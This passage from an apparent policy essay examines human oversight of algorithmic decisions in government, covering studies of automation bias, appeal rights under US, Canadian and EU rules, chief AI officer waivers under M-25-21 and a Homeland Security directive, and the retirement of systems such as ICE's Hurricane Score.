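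A European Commission experiment supports this pessimism. It had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from software. The professionals followed discriminatory software as often as software designed to be fair. The fair version reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it, according to the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025). HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a similar result from the University of Washington, where people choosing among equally qualified candidates copied the racial bias of simulated AI advice. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

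The best evidence on the other side comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomized trial in American child protection that covered 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided which families to investigate. For a random set of families, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions and could ignore it. Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall.

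Workers' meeting notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. They did not simply investigate the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers using the score made better decisions than the algorithm would have made alone. That estimate relies on modelling because the algorithm never made decisions on its own. Gaps in harm between racial groups, and between other groups, also appeared to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

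*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiting, found smaller gains. The software's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, where higher is better. The candidates whom recruiters picked from those recommendations scored 0.791, while recruiters who searched without the recommendations scored 0.813. The fairest results came when recruiters looked at the recommendations and then searched for themselves.

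Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested whether warning people about an AI's possible bias makes their decisions fairer. They asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole to defendants whose criminal histories were the same across races and sexes. People who saw balanced AI recommendations with a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias made less biased decisions than they did alone. But adding the chart was only marginally better than showing the balanced recommendations by themselves, and the bias figures were randomly generated. The experiment therefore does not show that people can correct a model that really is biased.

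These results are consistent with each other if oversight works when the reviewer has information that the software lacks. The social workers had details of the new allegation and could discuss them with colleagues. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, likewise reports that some judges outperform algorithmic recommendations, apparently by using additional information. A caseworker probably won't catch a wrong flag by looking only at the data behind the score, but may catch it by phoning the claimant.

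Green's alternative, institutional oversight, puts the burden of proof on the agency. The agency first asks whether the use is acceptable, then how much human judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the software is. If it wants people and software to work together, it must test the combination in experiments, first with laypeople and then with its own staff. The public or an elected body must then approve the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. But laboratory tests could never have measured hospital admissions. A small randomized trial on real cases, approved beforehand, would give better evidence.

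The invented agency could also test its reviewers continually by adding past flags it knows were wrong to their work and counting how many they catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known errors in training and setting productivity targets that do not penalise staff for overruling the software. A caseworker who quickly confirms 190 of the 200 flags in Group B would meet any quota but be wrong at least 150 times.

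Review also takes staff. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). "We just don't have the resources anymore," he said. Rojas was discussing IT and security tools, not decisions about benefits, and wanted to give unsupervised software minimal privileges and monitor it continuously. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans involved. A lack of staff is a weaker excuse for the claims software, because reviewing 600 flags a month at half an hour each would take 300 hours, the work of about two employees.

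### Making an appeal usable

A right to human review after the decision has another weakness that Green points out, which is that people must discover the mistake and ask for help after it has already hurt them. They can do so only if they know that software was involved, why it picked them, when they will get an answer, and who can reverse the decision. The agency's letter to a woman in Group B could cover all of this:

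> Our software selected your claim because the income you reported for March is lower than the income in your tax record. We have not decided that you owe anything, and we will keep paying you. Please send payslips, phone us or visit an office by 30 April. A caseworker who did not open this investigation will reply within 14 days and can close it.

The law seldom guarantees so much:

| | United States (M-25-21) | Canada (2023 directive) | European Union |
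|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Not required | From level II | For listed high-risk systems, from December 2027 |
| Reasons | Not required | For refusals, from level II | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Deadline for a reply | "Timely" | None set | One month for data protection requests, with extensions |
| Human review | "When appropriate" | A human decides from level III, and departments must explain any existing appeals | For many fully automated decisions |

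In his memorandum, Vought lets agencies use their existing appeal procedures and tells them to avoid unnecessary burdens on the person appealing. People cannot enforce these provisions in court under the memorandum alone, but other American laws often provide stronger rights. Agencies reported a working appeal process for fewer than 4% of high-impact systems in 2025. In July 2026 the entry for Answer Engine, an airport security screening tool, listed appeals as "not applicable". FedScoop reported that Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected because the tool could lead to someone being detained or unable to travel.

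The European right to human intervention comes from data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole that Green describes, ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. But national laws with suitable safeguards can authorise governments to make automated decisions, so protection varies. France has required notice and an appeal to a human reviewer since 2016. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) describes the French law as arguably the international gold standard.

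Under the AI Act, a human overseer's job includes protecting fundamental rights as well as checking accuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the overseer must therefore apply discrimination law, even if the software passes its supplier's fairness test.

Even an excellent appeal process helps only the people who appeal. If one in five of the 160 people in Group B appealed and won, the agency would correct 32 cases and leave 128 uncorrected. The agency should therefore search for similar cases after each successful appeal.

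### The duty to stop, and waivers

Under M-25-21, an agency must "safely discontinue" a high-impact AI function that lacks the required safeguards. It must also have a plan to suspend AI that performs badly, and must stop using that AI altogether if the agency cannot properly reduce the risks. The memorandum does not define "safely", but for a benefits agency it should at least mean that payments continue.

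The alternative is a waiver of one or more safeguards. Only the agency's chief AI officer can grant one, in writing and after assessing the risks of that particular system. There are two permitted grounds:

- The safeguard would increase risks to safety or rights overall.
- It would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

The officer must report the waiver and the evidence for it to the White House budget office within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid, and reassess it if conditions change significantly. The agency must publish a summary of any active waivers and the reasons for them, as far as law and government policy allow. If it has none, it must say so publicly.

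An agency short of reviewers could try to use the second ground to avoid human oversight. Staff cuts don't automatically meet the test, but the officer decides what counts as unacceptable and doesn't need anyone outside the agency to agree. The same officer is also responsible for promoting AI. The memorandum sets no final date for a waiver, so the annual certificate can keep it in force indefinitely.

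The Department of Homeland Security's new AI directive, which took effect in September 2026, goes further by letting the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including a ban on a particular use. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that a waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Bowman objected that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", and that the officer can grant waivers without an independent check by privacy or civil rights staff, notice to Congress or the public, or an end date. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, called the power "a loophole big enough to drive a truck through", because a capable officer could always put together a justification.

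The legal limit still has some value because M-25-21 is government-wide policy. Waiving one of its safeguards should still require one of its two grounds, a report to the budget office and a public summary. The critics' case is strongest for the department's own prohibitions, which are not in M-25-21. According to CDO Magazine, the 2025 version of the directive banned "unlawful or improper" large-scale monitoring. A waiver cannot make unlawful monitoring lawful, but it could permit lawful monitoring that the department considers improper.

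The question is practical because in September Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people. ICE said it would check whether any use of AI under the contract complied with the directive. Wilkinson does not report that anyone has used the new waiver power.

### Systems retired in 2026

Homeland Security retired four AI systems between January and July 2026, three of them high-impact. The best known is ICE's "Hurricane Score", in use since February 2019. It rated immigrants living in the community during their cases on a scale of one to five, with higher scores indicating a higher predicted risk that they would disappear. ICE also retired a résumé-screening tool it had introduced only that January. The Coast Guard retired a tool for spotting people in distress in the water, and Customs and Border Protection retired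 a low-risk programming tool.

High-impact systems without the required safeguards had to stop by 3 April, so the deadline could explain some of these withdrawals. But FedScoop reported no official reason for any of them, and no evidence links them to a failed test, an impact assessment or an appeal. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that the Hurricane Score had not helped ICE as intended. The department had also shut down two other immigration programs by an earlier compliance deadline at the end of 2024, but kept the Hurricane Score, according to Tech Policy Press. One of them looked for fraud in asylum applications. The deadlines may have prompted shutdowns in both years, but agencies also retire software because it is expensive, obsolete or useless.

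Amsterdam, by contrast, said it stopped Smart Check because it could not rule out discrimination. A similar explanation from ICE would help other agencies decide whether to keep comparable tools. It would matter even more to the people ICE scored over seven years. If officers used a high score to set the terms of someone's supervision, retiring the software did not change those terms. ICE would have to search its records to find who is still subject to them.
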